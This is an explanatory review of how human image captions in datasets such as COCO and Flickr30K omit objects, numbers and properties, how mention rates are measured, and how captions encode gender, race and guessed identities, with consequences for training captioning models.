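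The maxims are also hard to apply because their predictions depend on the reader. Hodosh and colleagues used them to explain why Flickr captions leave out what is visible, while Kamath and colleagues use them to explain why paid descriptions include the visible objects but leave out their number and arrangement. Both explanations are reasonable, but a COCO worker doesn't know who the reader is, so almost any choice of content could count as cooperative. A better test would keep the instructions the same and change only the reader or the purpose. Kamath and colleagues suggest a similar test, such as telling writers that the cat in the picture has just been adopted, but they did not try it.

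### Effects on models

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether models are weak at the kinds of reasoning that captions omit. They used four multiple-choice tests, on position, time, negation and counting, to compare 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a family of models that score how well a text fits an image. With larger models and more training data, scores did not improve on position or time, but they improved a little on negation and more on counting. The researchers extrapolate that reaching human scores this way would take an impractical amount of computing, though they acknowledge that such trends may not continue at much larger scales.

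Among the generative models tested, several scored above 97% on position, but the best score on negation was 64.7%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems.

The researchers lacked the resources to train a model from scratch on captions written under the new instructions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, which matches the share of captions that contained numbers under the new instructions. The model's score on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary training data, a difference of about 19 questions out of 507.

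The counting examples came from TallyQA, a set of questions about how many objects an image shows, not from captions. The experiment therefore supports the claim that more counting data helps a model count, but it doesn't show that captions written under better instructions would have the same effect. Kamath and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for position, negation or time.

### Differences between languages

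Kamath and colleagues say that speakers of all languages omit these four kinds of information. Their evidence is that an OpenCLIP model did no better overall when its training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It scored lower on three of the tests and slightly higher on negation. But a model's test score is only indirect evidence of what people write, and captions in different languages do differ. Berger and colleagues found numbers in 13% of English and Japanese captions, 19% of German ones and 34% of Chinese ones. Most of the Chinese captions describe a separate set of images, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Negation, though, appears in fewer than 1 in 200 captions in each of English, German and Chinese.

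Instructions could also cause differences between captions in different languages. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, 2017) compares Dutch, German and English captions and treats task design and the writers' culture as separate influences. Berger and colleagues warn that the wording of the guidelines may affect their results.

Crossmodal-3600 avoids this problem because all its writers had the same guidelines. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) translated its captions from seven languages into English and listed the objects, relations and attributes in each one. They then pooled three captions of each image, either all from one language or each from a different language.

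| Average per image | Three captions, one language | Three captions, three languages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 2.98 | 4.35 | 46.0% |
| Relations | 1.77 | 2.94 | 66.1% |
| Attributes | 1.78 | 2.97 | 66.8% |

Ye and colleagues report that adding a French and a Chinese caption to an English one raised the number of objects mentioned from 2.59 to 3.71, an increase of 43%. Many of the objects missing from the English captions were in the background.

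Some of this increase may come from differences between individuals. According to Berger and Ponti, Crossmodal-3600 used only two writers per language, so three captions in one language come from at most two people, while three captions in different languages come from three. COCO allows a comparison with many more writers, because about 2,100 Japanese annotators wrote new captions for its images, called STAIR Captions. Berger and Ponti found that these mention clothing about twice as often as the English captions do, and body parts one and a half times as often. The English captions mention kitchen utensils, buildings and furniture about 1.4 times as often as the Japanese ones.

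The Japanese writers had different instructions. They had to describe only what was happening and what was on display, and nobody told them to leave out unimportant details, which could explain some of their extra mentions of clothing. But Japanese writers also mention clothing more often in Crossmodal-3600, where everyone had the same guidelines. The difference is probably real, then, although it may come mostly from shirts, the only garment that Japanese writers mentioned significantly more often in both collections.

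## Measuring which objects people mention

Researchers measure omission by taking the images labeled with a category, such as clock, and counting how many have a caption that names a clock. COCO allows this because different people made its labels and its captions. The result depends on which words count as naming the category, whether researchers use one caption per image or all five, and how they average the categories. Studies of COCO have made these choices differently and report different figures.

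### Matching words to categories

Caption writers often don't use COCO's category names, so measuring which objects they mention requires a list of words for each category. For *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) took the 1,000 most common words in COCO captions and assigned them by hand to categories where they fitted. Seven of the 80 categories matched none of these words and were excluded from the analysis. Those seven may be among the least mentioned, since a category whose names are all rare in captions must either appear in few photographs or rarely be named when it does.

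*Object Counts! Bringing Explicit Detections Back into Image Captioning* (2018) uses an automatic method. It looks for the category name, then for the main noun of a longer name, so that "table" matches dining table. Finally it looks for synonyms and narrower terms in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Applied to the five captions of the invented cake photograph, each step raises the count:

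| Words that count as a match | Labelled categories named by any caption | Average per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Exact category name only | 2 of 7 | 1.2 |
| Also the main noun ("table") | 3 of 7 | 1.6 |
| Also synonyms and narrower terms ("woman", "lady") | 4 of 7 | 2.6 |

Wider matching also produces false matches, such as "hot dog" for the category dog. *Object Counts!* avoids most of these by counting a word only in images where annotators labelled the category. The phrase "hot dog" can then count as a mention of a dog only if the picture also contains a dog.

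A newer matcher, in *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), reduces nouns to their dictionary forms and checks single words and two-word sequences against a list for each category. A word on no list still counts if its first meaning in WordNet falls under a category. The matcher can miss paraphrases, according to the paper.

Image 1180 in COCO's 2014 validation set is labeled with person, cake, dining table, knife, fork, bowl and chair, but its five captions name only the first three. One caption, "A woman in a silly hat cuts the cake", implies a knife without naming it, so a matcher that looks for nouns misses the knife. Three captions mention the hat, but it isn't counted because hat is not one of COCO's object categories.

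### One caption or any of five

With the widest matching, the five captions of the cake photograph together name 57% of its labelled categories, while a single caption names 37% on average. The mention rate measures what one person tends to say, so it corresponds to the single-caption figure. The pooled figure covers the whole set of reference captions and counts the knife, which one writer mentioned, the same as the cake, which all five mentioned.

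How the rates are averaged over categories can change the result just as much. Suppose 900 images contain a person and captions mention the person in 810 of them, while 100 images contain a cup and captions mention it in 20. Pooling the two categories gives 830 of 1,000, or 83%. Averaging their rates, 90% and 20%, gives 55%. The pooled figure mostly reflects people, who appear in a large share of COCO's photographs.

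The result also depends on how many things the annotators listed. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues, 2015) used 500 photographs from the Flickr 8K collection, for which workers had written 100,000 labels covering background as well as objects. The photographs had an average of 8.04 main objects, and captions mentioned an average of 2.7 of them, or 34%. A synonym list was unnecessary because several workers had named each object, and their different names served as synonyms.

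This is one of the cleaner measurements of omission, but it doesn't apply directly to COCO. COCO labels only 80 object categories, so the same caption would usually cover a larger share of the labels. In the cake photograph, adding the window and the plates to the labels would lower the average caption's share from 37% (2.6 of 7) to 29% (2.6 of 9).

### The word-agreement model

Chen and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the mention rate from captions alone. Suppose k people have captioned an image and one more person then captions it too. For a given word, such as "elephant", the model treats the extra caption as a prediction and the k earlier ones as references.

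Recall is the share of the word's uses in the references that the extra writer matches. Precision is the share of the extra writer's uses that match the references. Each reference containing the word counts separately, so if three of four references contain "elephant" and the extra writer uses it too, that gives three matches. If the extra writer uses "elephant" and no reference does, that counts as one error.

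Let p be the word's mention rate and q the probability that the object is in an image. Chen and colleagues assume that p is the same in every image containing the object, that nobody uses the word when the object is absent, and that the writers choose independently of each other. The expected counts per image are then:

- Uses of the word in the references: kpq, because each of the k writers uses it with probability pq.
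- Matches: kp²q, because a reference writer and the extra writer must both use it.
- Unsupported uses: qp(1 − p)ᵏ, because the extra writer must use it and all k others must leave it out.

Dividing the matches by the uses in the references gives

recall = kp²q / kpq = p.

Dividing the matches by the matches plus the unsupported uses gives

precision = kp²q / (kp²q + qp(1 − p)ᵏ) = pk / (pk + (1 − p)ᵏ).

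The frequency of the object, q, cancels out of both, so a rare object can have high recall. Chen and colleagues found high recall for "elephant".

The next table uses three values of the mention rate p. The middle value, 0.26, is the rate for chairs in a 2012 study, described below, of image collections other than COCO. The last column gives 1 − (1 − p)⁵, the chance that at least one of five writers uses the word if they choose independently.

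| Mention rate p (equal to recall) | Precision with 1 reference | Precision with 4 references | Named by any of five captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 41% |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 97% |

For example, when p = 0.26 and there are four references, pk is 1.04 and (1 − p)⁴ is 0.30, so precision is 1.04 / 1.34, or 78%. The two values of 78% in that row measure different things and are equal by coincidence. Precision looks high partly because of the weighting. If each of the extra writer's uses counted once, the references would support 1 − 0.74⁴, or 70%, of them.

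The model's curve closely fit Chen and colleagues' data for the 1,000 words they studied. When they reduced the number of references from four to one, recall did not change and precision fell, as the formulas predict. Nouns such as "elephant" and "tennis" had a high p, while adjectives such as "bright" had a low one.

Words differ in p partly because of synonyms. If 80% of writers mention a bicycle and half of them call it a "bike", each word has a p of only 0.4. "Elephant" has no common synonym, so its p isn't split this way.

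### Why five writers are not independent

78% is too high for real chairs, because p varies between photographs. Most people would mention a single armchair in an otherwise empty room, but few would mention chairs in the background of a birthday party.

Suppose that 80% of writers mention the chairs in a quarter of the photographs that contain them, and 8% do in the rest. The average is still 0.26. At least one of five writers almost always names a chair in the first group, but only 34% of the time in the second. Across both groups, at least one of five captions names a chair 51% of the time, compared with 78% if every photograph had the same 26% mention rate. If writers agreed completely about which chairs to mention, the figure would be 26% for any number of captions. Variation between photographs can only lower the chance that at least one caption names a chair, so 78% is the maximum for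 an average of 0.26, unless writers avoided repeating one another.

The same variation distorts the model's estimate of p. Recall is computed only from images where at least one reference uses the word, and most of those images show prominent chairs. In this example, the recall computed from captions would be about 0.63, more than twice the true average of 0.26. Because the calculation excludes objects that nobody mentions, Chen and colleagues' recall is a good measure of how far writers agree on a word, but measuring omission requires object labels.

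Misra and colleagues found evidence in COCO that whether annotators leave out an object depends on the photograph. They trained a classifier to predict which words appear in captions, and it performed better when it estimated from each image how likely annotators were to mention an object than when it used one fixed mention rate per word.

Five captions are also too few to estimate how often people would mention an object in a single photograph. If a quarter of people would mention it, there is a 24% chance that five independent writers all leave it out. With fifteen writers, the chance falls to about 1%. *Generating Image Descriptions via Sequential Cross-Modal Alignment Guided by Human Gaze* (2020) uses a Dutch corpus of 4,604 spoken descriptions of 307 COCO images, or about 15 per image, though Dutch speakers may choose to mention different objects than COCO's writers do.

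The assumption that nobody names an absent object is also only approximately true. In the benchmark used by *NOBODY Was There* (2026), a paper on captions that mention people who are not in the picture, human captions mention a person for 93.1% of the images with one and for 12.5% of the images without. For rare objects, even a small error rate matters. If 1% of images contain a skateboard, half of the writers who see one mention it, and one writer in 200 mentions one when there is none, then about half of all mentions are false and q no longer cancels out of the precision formula.

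### What makes an object worth mentioning

In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, Alexander Berg, Tamara Berg and colleagues (2012) measured how often people mentioned the objects in photographs they described, using two collections other than COCO. The rates in the two collections were 0.91 and 0.84 for people and animals, and 0.53 and 0.55 for inanimate things. The rate was 0.99 for horses and 0.26 for chairs. People were also more likely to mention an object if it was large, near the centre of the picture, or in a setting where it would not usually be found.

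These factors overlap. Someone who photographs a horse usually puts it in the middle, while chairs mostly appear in a picture because they are in the room. The gap between 0.99 and 0.26 therefore reflects how people take photographs as well as how they describe them, and annotators might mention a horse at the edge of a COCO street scene much less often.

Spain and Perona (2008), in *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, studied the order in which people name objects in photographs. They used 97 photographs that Stephen Shore took while travelling in North America, and had 25 people name ten objects in each. Two people's lists for the same photograph typically had about two-thirds of their objects in common. Many of the objects listed were named by fewer than five of the 25 people.

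Spain and Perona define an object's importance as the probability that a viewer names it first. Estimating this directly would take hundreds of people, because many objects are named first less than 1% of the time. They instead modelled each viewer's list of ten objects as balls drawn from an urn without replacement, with larger balls for more important objects. If a dog, a car and a tree have importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a person who has named the dog names the car next with probability 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. This model lets the estimates use all ten positions, which give much more information than the first alone.

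The simple urn model failed for many photographs with one dominant object in the middle. Most people named that object at once, but 10 to 30% never named it. Spain and Perona suggest that some people find it so obvious that they move past it, and they changed the model so that a person can draw a first ball and discard it. It is much harder to leave the main subject out of a sentence about a photograph than out of a list of ten objects, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people always mention what is most prominent.

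Their statistical model could also predict importance fairly well without information about what the objects were. The first feature selected for it was the distance from the centre of the image to the nearest part of the object. The model predicted importance better than a standard measure of how visually striking an object is, but less well than people did. For example, it ranked a fire hydrant much lower than viewers did.

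On COCO, *Object Counts!* gives indirect evidence that an object's size affects whether people mention it. It trained captioning systems on lists of the labelled objects instead of on the images, and then removed parts of the lists. The captions agreed less with the human references as more was removed, but agreement fell less when the largest objects were kept than when a random selection was kept. Giving a system each object's size also helped more than giving it each object's distance from the centre.

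The paper then removed one category at a time. The loss of agreement had a weak but statistically significant correlation (0.23) with how often captions mention the category when it is present, and no significant correlation with how many images contain it. For example, removing chair or dining table reduced agreement only slightly, although both are common in COCO.

### Mention rates in COCO

Three measurements compare COCO's captions with its object labels.

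| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | Any of five captions, 73 categories, about 80,000 training images | The least mentioned category appears in captions about half as often as in the images |
| *Intention Oriented Image Captions with Guiding Objects* (2018) | All five captions together, 80 categories, Karpathy split | Captions name the average category in 61% of the images labelled with it |
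| *MM-GEN* (2025) | Human captions of images containing each category | A quarter of categories are named in only 25% of the images that contain them |

Misra and colleagues also looked at the size of the objects that captions leave out. In many of the 20 categories with the largest gap between labels and captions, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. This fits the 2012 findings on other image collections.

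The three results are hard to reconcile. If even the least mentioned category were named half the time, an average of 61% would allow only about 18 of the 80 categories to be named almost always, with the rest near 50%. COCO has ten animal categories, and trains, buses and pizzas are also hard to leave out, so some categories probably fall far below 50% by the second study's count. Misra and colleagues may have used a broader list of synonyms, and their list covered only 73 categories. The *MM-GEN* figure is lower still. Counting one caption per image or using a narrow list of synonyms would lower it.

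The second row also shows that the five captions of an image together name 2.01 different categories on average. A reasonable overall estimate for COCO is that a set of five captions names about 60% of the labelled categories when every category counts equally. The variation between categories matters more than this average, because it ranges from animals that captions almost always name to household objects that they usually leave out.

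COCO's instructions told workers to leave out unimportant details, so a writer who left out a spoon was following them. *MM-GEN* mistakenly says that the annotators were asked to describe "all relevant details", and takes its result as a sign that even high-quality human captions miss many details. It is right that such captions are poor training material for recognising spoons, but the low rates don't show that the writers were careless.

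### Whether people see what they leave out

A writer might omit an object because it didn't seem worth mentioning or because they never noticed it. Eye-tracking can partly separate these two cases. In *Human Attention in Image Captioning*, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) recorded five postgraduate students as they looked at 1,000 PASCAL photographs and described each in one spoken sentence. The photographs came with outlines of objects and background areas in 222 categories, so the researchers could tell which object each fixation (a pause of the gaze on one spot) fell on.

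The students had looked at 96% of the objects they described, but they described only 44% of the objects they looked at. They spent an average of 1.68 seconds on an object they went on to mention and 0.52 seconds on one they didn't. The first object in a description received about half of all fixations and the second about a fifth. Because half a second is long enough to recognise most everyday things, these results suggest that selection is the main cause of omission.

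Sulewski, Amme and colleagues (2026), in *Active Visual Semantics*, ran a similar study on COCO photographs. Five German speakers viewed 4,080 scenes for four seconds each. After a random quarter of the scenes, they had eight seconds to describe aloud what they had just seen. Two raters judged whether the target of each fixation appeared in the description. On average, 82.8% of the targets appeared in the viewer's own description, 13.1% appeared only in another participant's, and 4.1% appeared in nobody's.

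This result differs from the 44% because He and colleagues count each object once, while Sulewski and colleagues count every fixation, and people look many times at the things they go on to describe. In He and colleagues' data, 63% of fixations were on objects that the student described and another 16% were on background that the student described. The total of 79% is similar to Sulewski and colleagues' result.

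The split between a viewer's own description and other people's is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 12.5 points for each share. The share that nobody mentioned varied by only 0.4 points. The participants also knew they might have to describe any scene, which may have drawn their eyes to things they could talk about. Both studies had only five viewers for this analysis, and neither tested COCO's original writers, who could look at a picture for as long as they liked but had little reason to look for long.

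### Telling omission from matching failures and missing labels

When no caption appears to name a labelled category, the writers may have left it out, the matcher may have missed the word they used, or the label may be wrong. The last two problems make the captions look less complete than they are. For example, some annotators marked a single armchair as both a chair and a couch, so a caption that uses only the word "chair" will seem to omit a couch.

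Missing labels have the opposite effect. Penquitt and colleagues found that COCO's annotators often missed objects in dense groups and partly visible objects in cluttered rooms, and caption writers are unlikely to mention those either. Suppose 100 photographs contain a cup, and annotators labelled it in 80 of them. If captions mention the cup in 24 of those 80 and in one of the other 20, the measured rate is 24 of 80, or 30%, while the true rate is 25 of 100, or 25%.

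A researcher can correct for matching failures and wrong labels by checking a sample by hand. Suppose annotators labelled cups in 1,000 images and the matcher finds a cup in the captions of 300. The researcher checks 100 of the other 700 and finds 10 whose captions name the cup in other words and 5 that contain no cup. Across all 700, that implies 70 more mentions and 35 wrong labels, so the corrected rate is 370 of 965, or 38%, instead of 30%. Finding missing labels takes far longer because it means searching photographs where nobody marked a cup. The audits already include that search for COCO's 2017 validation images.

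## How captions describe people and properties

Caption writers choose a noun for each object they mention and decide which of its properties to state. They rarely state properties that are very ordinary for that object. When describing people, though, they often add a job, a relationship or an origin that the photograph doesn't show.

### Typical properties

In an example from Misra and colleagues, annotators called a scooter in one photograph yellow but didn't give the colour of the bananas in another, because readers expect bananas to be yellow. A scooter could be almost any colour, so "yellow" tells the reader something new. Grice's maxim of Quantity predicts this difference.

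Captions are a poor guide to what things usually look like, because writers tend to mention unusual properties more often than typical ones. Suppose that 95 of 100 photographed bananas are yellow and five are green, and that writers state the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and half of the green ones. On average, the captions will mention 1.9 yellow bananas and 2.5 green ones, so someone who counted colour words would conclude that most bananas are green.

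How often captions mention a property depends on the object that has it. A single mention rate for "yellow" would average scooters, whose captions often include the word, with bananas, whose captions rarely do.

### Choosing a noun

*Object Naming in Language and Vision* (Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda, 2020) presents ManyNames, a dataset built to measure how far people agree on what to call an object. It covers about 25,000 objects in photographs from Visual Genome, whose images all come from COCO. About 36 workers saw each object with a box around it and typed the first name that came to mind.

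| Kind of object | Average number of names | Share of people using the most common name |
|---|---|---|
| All objects | 2.9 | 75.2% |
| People | 4.3 | 59.0% |
| Clothing | 3.2 | 70.1% |
| Food | 2.9 | 76.4% |
| Animals and plants | 1.5 | 94.5% |

These figures exclude names that only one worker gave, but they still understate agreement because workers sometimes named different things in the same box, such as a bed and the toy lying on it. *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming* (Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues) found that this was the main source of noise and released a cleaned version of the data.

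Names for people vary so much partly because each name conveys a different fact. "Woman" gives gender and rough age, while "tennis player" gives an activity. *Woman or tennis player?* (Gualdoni, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2022) shows two ManyNames pictures of women playing tennis. For the first, 17 participants wrote "woman", eight "tennis player", four "player" and two "athlete". For the second, 30 of 35 wrote "woman". The chance that two participants chose the same name is 37% for the first picture and 74% for the second.

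Gualdoni and colleagues explain such differences by how typical the object looks. They used a computer vision model to represent each object as a list of numbers and averaged the lists for all objects with the same name. They then compared about 17,000 objects with the averages for their most common and second most common names. People agreed more on a name when the object resembled the first average and less when it resembled the second. The first tennis picture, for example, was closer to the average tennis player. The effects are modest. A change of one standard deviation in resemblance to either average moved their measure of disagreement by 0.09, against an average of 1.27.

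The gender of the person pictured also affects how often people name them by their sport. Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023), in *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision*, studied ManyNames pictures of people playing sports. Each picture had received at least one gender word, such as "man" or "girl", and at least one sport name, such as "surfer". Sport names made up 46.2% of these words for 1,219 men and boys and 34.9% for 527 women and girls. A model trained on the names showed a similar gap on 89 test images, with 48.5% for men and boys and 36.6% for women and girls.

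Harrison and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to think of a woman playing sport as an athlete. That is plausible, but their analysis did not account for which sport each person was playing. Baseball has several names for its players, such as "batter", "catcher" and "pitcher". If the men in the pictures play more baseball, some of the gap between men and women could come from the sport.

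### Gender and skin colour in COCO

COCO's object labels mark people but do not record their gender or skin colour. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, added labels for both to 28,315 people in 15,762 of the 2014 validation images, choosing people who appeared large enough to judge. Three workers labelled each person's apparent gender as male, female or unsure, and their skin colour on a six-point scale. These labels describe how people look to others, which may not match how they identify.

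In a study by Zhao and colleagues, workers labeled 47.4% of the people in the images as male and 23.7% as female. For the other 29%, the workers were unsure or did not reach a majority. The researchers classed 61.0% of the people as lighter-skinned and 8.1% as darker-skinned. They classed only 226 images as showing a darker-skinned woman or girl.

Earlier studies of gender in COCO labelled an image as male or female if any caption contained "man" or "woman", and dropped images whose captions mentioned both. Zhao and colleagues compared these labels with people's judgements of the images. For the 5,413 images that the captions had labelled, the two methods agreed on 66.3% and contradicted each other on 1.4%. People could not reliably assign a single gender to the other 32.3%, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women. The captions also gave the right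 label for only a third of the 10,780 images that people could label. Gender words in captions are therefore rarely wrong when people can judge gender from the image, but they are a poor guide to who is in the pictures.

Writers almost always mention a person's gender and almost never mention race. According to Harrison and colleagues, about 5% of the names for people in their data are neutral words such as "person" or "child". Zhao and colleagues searched the 2014 training captions for racial terms and estimated that writers used one for 0.03% of people who appear white and 0.54% of people who appear Black. When a caption called someone white, it also mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time. This resembles the pattern for bananas, where writers leave out what they take to be the norm. The search also found 1,691 uses of offensive language, including racial slurs.

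To see whether captions differ in other ways, Zhao and colleagues masked the people in each image and paired images of darker-skinned people with the most similar images of lighter-skinned people. They kept the closest 40% of the pairs, or 876 images. They then measured how positive the captions were and trained classifiers to guess a person's skin colour from the caption alone. A classifier score of 0.50 means guessing at random, and 1.00 means no errors.

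| Measure on the paired images | Human captions | Captions from six models |
|---|---|---|
| How much more positive captions of lighter-skinned people are, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.015 | 0.003 to 0.010 |
| Classifier using the meaning of the whole sentence | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Classifier using the 100 most common words | 0.62 | 0.63 to 0.68 |

Human writers evidently describe similar scenes somewhat differently depending on who is in them. But masking people in the images also hides their clothes and actions, which captions often describe, so real differences between the pictures could explain part of the result.

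The models' captions differed less in overall meaning but at least as much in word choice. For example, one model tended to write "road" in captions for images of darker-skinned people and "street" for similar scenes with lighter-skinned people. Four of the six models scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher on images of lighter-skinned people under CIDEr, which measures overlap with the reference captions. SPICE scores, which compare objects and attributes, showed no difference.

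Zhao and colleagues warn that bias seems to be growing in newer models, but their evidence for a trend is weak. They compared six models, and many of the differences between them are within the margin of error. All six date from 2021 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about current systems.

### Guesses about jobs, relationships and origins

Caption writers also state things that nobody could know from the picture. van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, describes a photograph of a woman and a man standing and looking at each other. One of the five captions says just that. Three of the others make the man her boss or manager, and the fifth calls them both employees of the restaurant chain Sonic. He found six kinds of such unwarranted inference:

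| Kind of guess | Example |
|---|---|
| Activity | A manager is discussing an employee's performance |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is African-American, whatever the country |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A climber is fastening his harness to have some fun |
| Relationship | Older people with children are their parents |
| Status or job | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer |

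Van Miltenburg read only part of Flickr30K and did not estimate how often its caption writers guess. They guessed even though they were instructed not to make unfounded assumptions. None of COCO's seven instructions forbids guessing someone's job or family ties, so there is little reason to expect fewer guesses in COCO.

He did count mentions of race for babies. Among 697 Flickr30K images whose captions contain the word "baby", he found 504 with white babies, 66 with Asian babies and 36 with Black babies. Captions mentioned race for five of the images with white babies (about 1%), three of those with Asian babies (about 5%) and four of those with Black babies (about 11%). These counts are very small, but the differences are in the same direction as in the COCO figures.

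Caption writers in other languages do the same. Van Miltenburg found that Dutch and German writers often took a woman with an infant to be the mother. For one picture, writers in Dutch, German and English all suggested that the woman was a grandmother.

When annotators agree on a label, a guess can look like a fact. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018), in *Talking about other people*, warn that a label doesn't become true because many people apply it. *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) argues that captions containing unwarranted inferences are an unreliable basis for evaluation.

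*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) looks for three kinds of wrongly included content: things a picture can't show, such as a person's occupation; descriptions that are too specific; and things that could be visible but aren't in this image. Only the last is a hallucination in the usual sense. Object labels can't catch most of these errors. For example, a checker that treats "boss" as a word for person will accept a caption that mentions a boss if it finds a person in the image.

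### Captions that add a person

Captions sometimes also add a person who is not in the image. *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) tests this on 307 photographs and 1,306 edited copies, each with one object removed. None of the images come from COCO's usual test sets, and 664 of them have no person in their annotations. People wrote about ten captions for each image in response to the prompt "Make your best guess of what might be happening in this scene", and the models received the same prompt.

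| Captions of images without people | Mention a person | State that a person is there |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| 22 open models, average | 48.8% | about 34% |
| Lowest open model (Idefics3-8B) | 18.1% | 11.6% |
| Highest open model (Qwen3.8-27B) | 65.2% | 31.9% |

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each mentioned a person in more than half of their captions. Agreement with the human captions fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and again to GPT-6 Astra, even though the models improved in general.

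Models usually describe a scene of objects as something a person is doing. For a picture of an empty chair in front of a running video game, Qwen3-VL-8B described a person immersed in the game. In the most typical human caption, a person had been gaming there. On average, the open models mentioned a person in 73% of scenes with tools and 58% of scenes with tableware, but in only 23% of scenes with animals. The rate at which human captions mentioned a person hardly changed with the objects.

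Annotators also had better grounds for mentioning a person. Madinei and colleagues checked the most typical human caption of each image and found that 39 of the 664 mentioned one. In 16 of these images, part of a person was visible after all, such as a hand holding a cup. Eleven captions referred to a depicted person, such as a face in a framed photo, or used a phrase such as "lifeguard station". In nine, the annotator inferred an owner or user from belongings or traces, and the other three were word-matching errors.

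The prompt invited guesses, so the rates may be lower when a model only has to describe a picture, as COCO's writers did. The rates also depend on the type of image. Eight of the models mentioned a person in only 11.7% of captions for another set of photographs without people, many of them close-ups of one object.

Readers seem to mind when a model's caption mentions a person and the human caption doesn't. Human judges chose between a model's caption and a human caption of the same length. They preferred the model's caption 34.5% of the time when neither mentioned a person, but only 20.2% of the time when only the model's did. The drop came almost entirely from captions that stated a person was there, rather than from phrases such as "ready for guests".

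The behaviour is also fairly easy to change. Madinei and colleagues fine-tuned the open models on 5,844 pairs of captions, and in most pairs the preferred caption was the one that didn't mention an absent person. Among the 14 models not used to make the pairs, the average rate fell from 46.4% to 10.4%. The 22 models still described visible people nearly as often as before. Instructing a model not to mention people unless they were visible worked less well, lowering one model's rate from 64.8% to 45.2%.

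### Should captions name race or gender?

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators not to label gender or use racial terms, since writers make assumptions about both and apply racial terms unequally. But they cite earlier studies in which blind and low-vision people wanted captions to include race in certain contexts. Leaving someone's appearance out of a caption matters little to sighted readers, who can see the picture, but blind readers may have no other way to learn it.

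Captions also affect the people in the pictures. Zhao and colleagues cite 2021 research in which Cynthia Bennett and colleagues examined how people want automatic image descriptions to label their race, gender and disability. Even when a reader wants to know someone's race, a model may not be able to identify it reliably, and that person may not accept the label.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues sorted the descriptions of people in part of Flickr30K into 20 kinds of property, from hair and clothing to religion and social group. They argue that automatic descriptions of religion, weight or social group would probably do more harm than good, and they ask whether visual information alone is enough to predict each kind of label. In COCO, it is often not enough to predict gender, since Zhao and colleagues' workers reached no answer for 29% of the people. The workers contradicted each other most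 often about children, people with hidden faces and people whose looks didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

One possible compromise is to describe visible features, such as skin tone, hair or clothing, and leave identity unstated unless another source confirms it. This would give blind readers some of what sighted readers see without presenting a guess as fact. Writers would need to do this for everyone, because describing skin tone only for darker-skinned people would repeat the pattern in COCO's captions.

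## Training models on captions that leave things out

A model cannot learn from COCO's captions whether an unmentioned object was absent from the image or merely left out. Misra and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers to predict which of the 1,000 most common caption words go with an image. A word was labeled 1 for an image if any of the image's five captions used it and 0 otherwise. In the invented cake photograph, "bottle" would be labeled 0 even though a bottle is in plain view, which makes the label a false negative.

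Training then penalises the classifier for a correct answer. When the label is 0, the usual penalty is −ln(1 − h), where h is the probability the classifier gives the word. A classifier that gives the bottle a 95% probability gets a penalty of 3.0, while one that gives it 10% gets about 0.1. Over many images, the lowest total penalty goes to a classifier that predicts how often people mention bottles in pictures like this one, which can be far below how often the pictures contain them.

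Captioning models learn to give a high probability to each word that a person wrote, which leaves less for the words that nobody wrote. The effect is similar to labeling the unwritten words with explicit zeros.

### Separating presence from mention

Misra and colleagues split the prediction in two. For each word, one classifier, v, estimates the probability that the thing is visible in the image. Another, r, estimates the probability that a person would mention it, with one value for when it is there, r(1|1), and one for when it is not, r(1|0). Together they give the probability of a mention:

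h = r(1|1) · v + r(1|0) · (1 − v).

Here r(1|1) is the estimated probability, for a single image, that annotators mention an object that is present. Training compares only h, the predicted probability of a mention, with the captions, so v, the predicted probability that the object is present, can stay high for an object that nobody mentioned.

Suppose that v is 0.95 for the bottle, that r(1|1) is 0.1 because few people would mention a bottle at a birthday party, and that r(1|0) is 0. Then h is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, which is consistent with captions that don't mention the bottle.

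| No caption mentions the bottle | Plain classifier | Misra and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability that the bottle is there | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability compared with the captions | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Penalty | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| Rise in penalty per unit rise in the estimate of presence | 20 | 0.11 |

The last row shows how strongly training pushes down the estimate of presence. This push is about 180 times weaker in the two-part model. If the bottle were the main subject of the photograph, r(1|1) might be 0.9. The same v would then give an h of 0.855, and the model would predict that people mention the bottle.

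### Why captions alone cannot fix v and r

An h of 0.095 also results from v = 0.1 and r(1|1) = 0.95, meaning that the bottle is probably absent but people would mention it if it were there. Both explanations fit the captions equally well, and more captions wouldn't show which is right because they would only make the estimate of h more precise.

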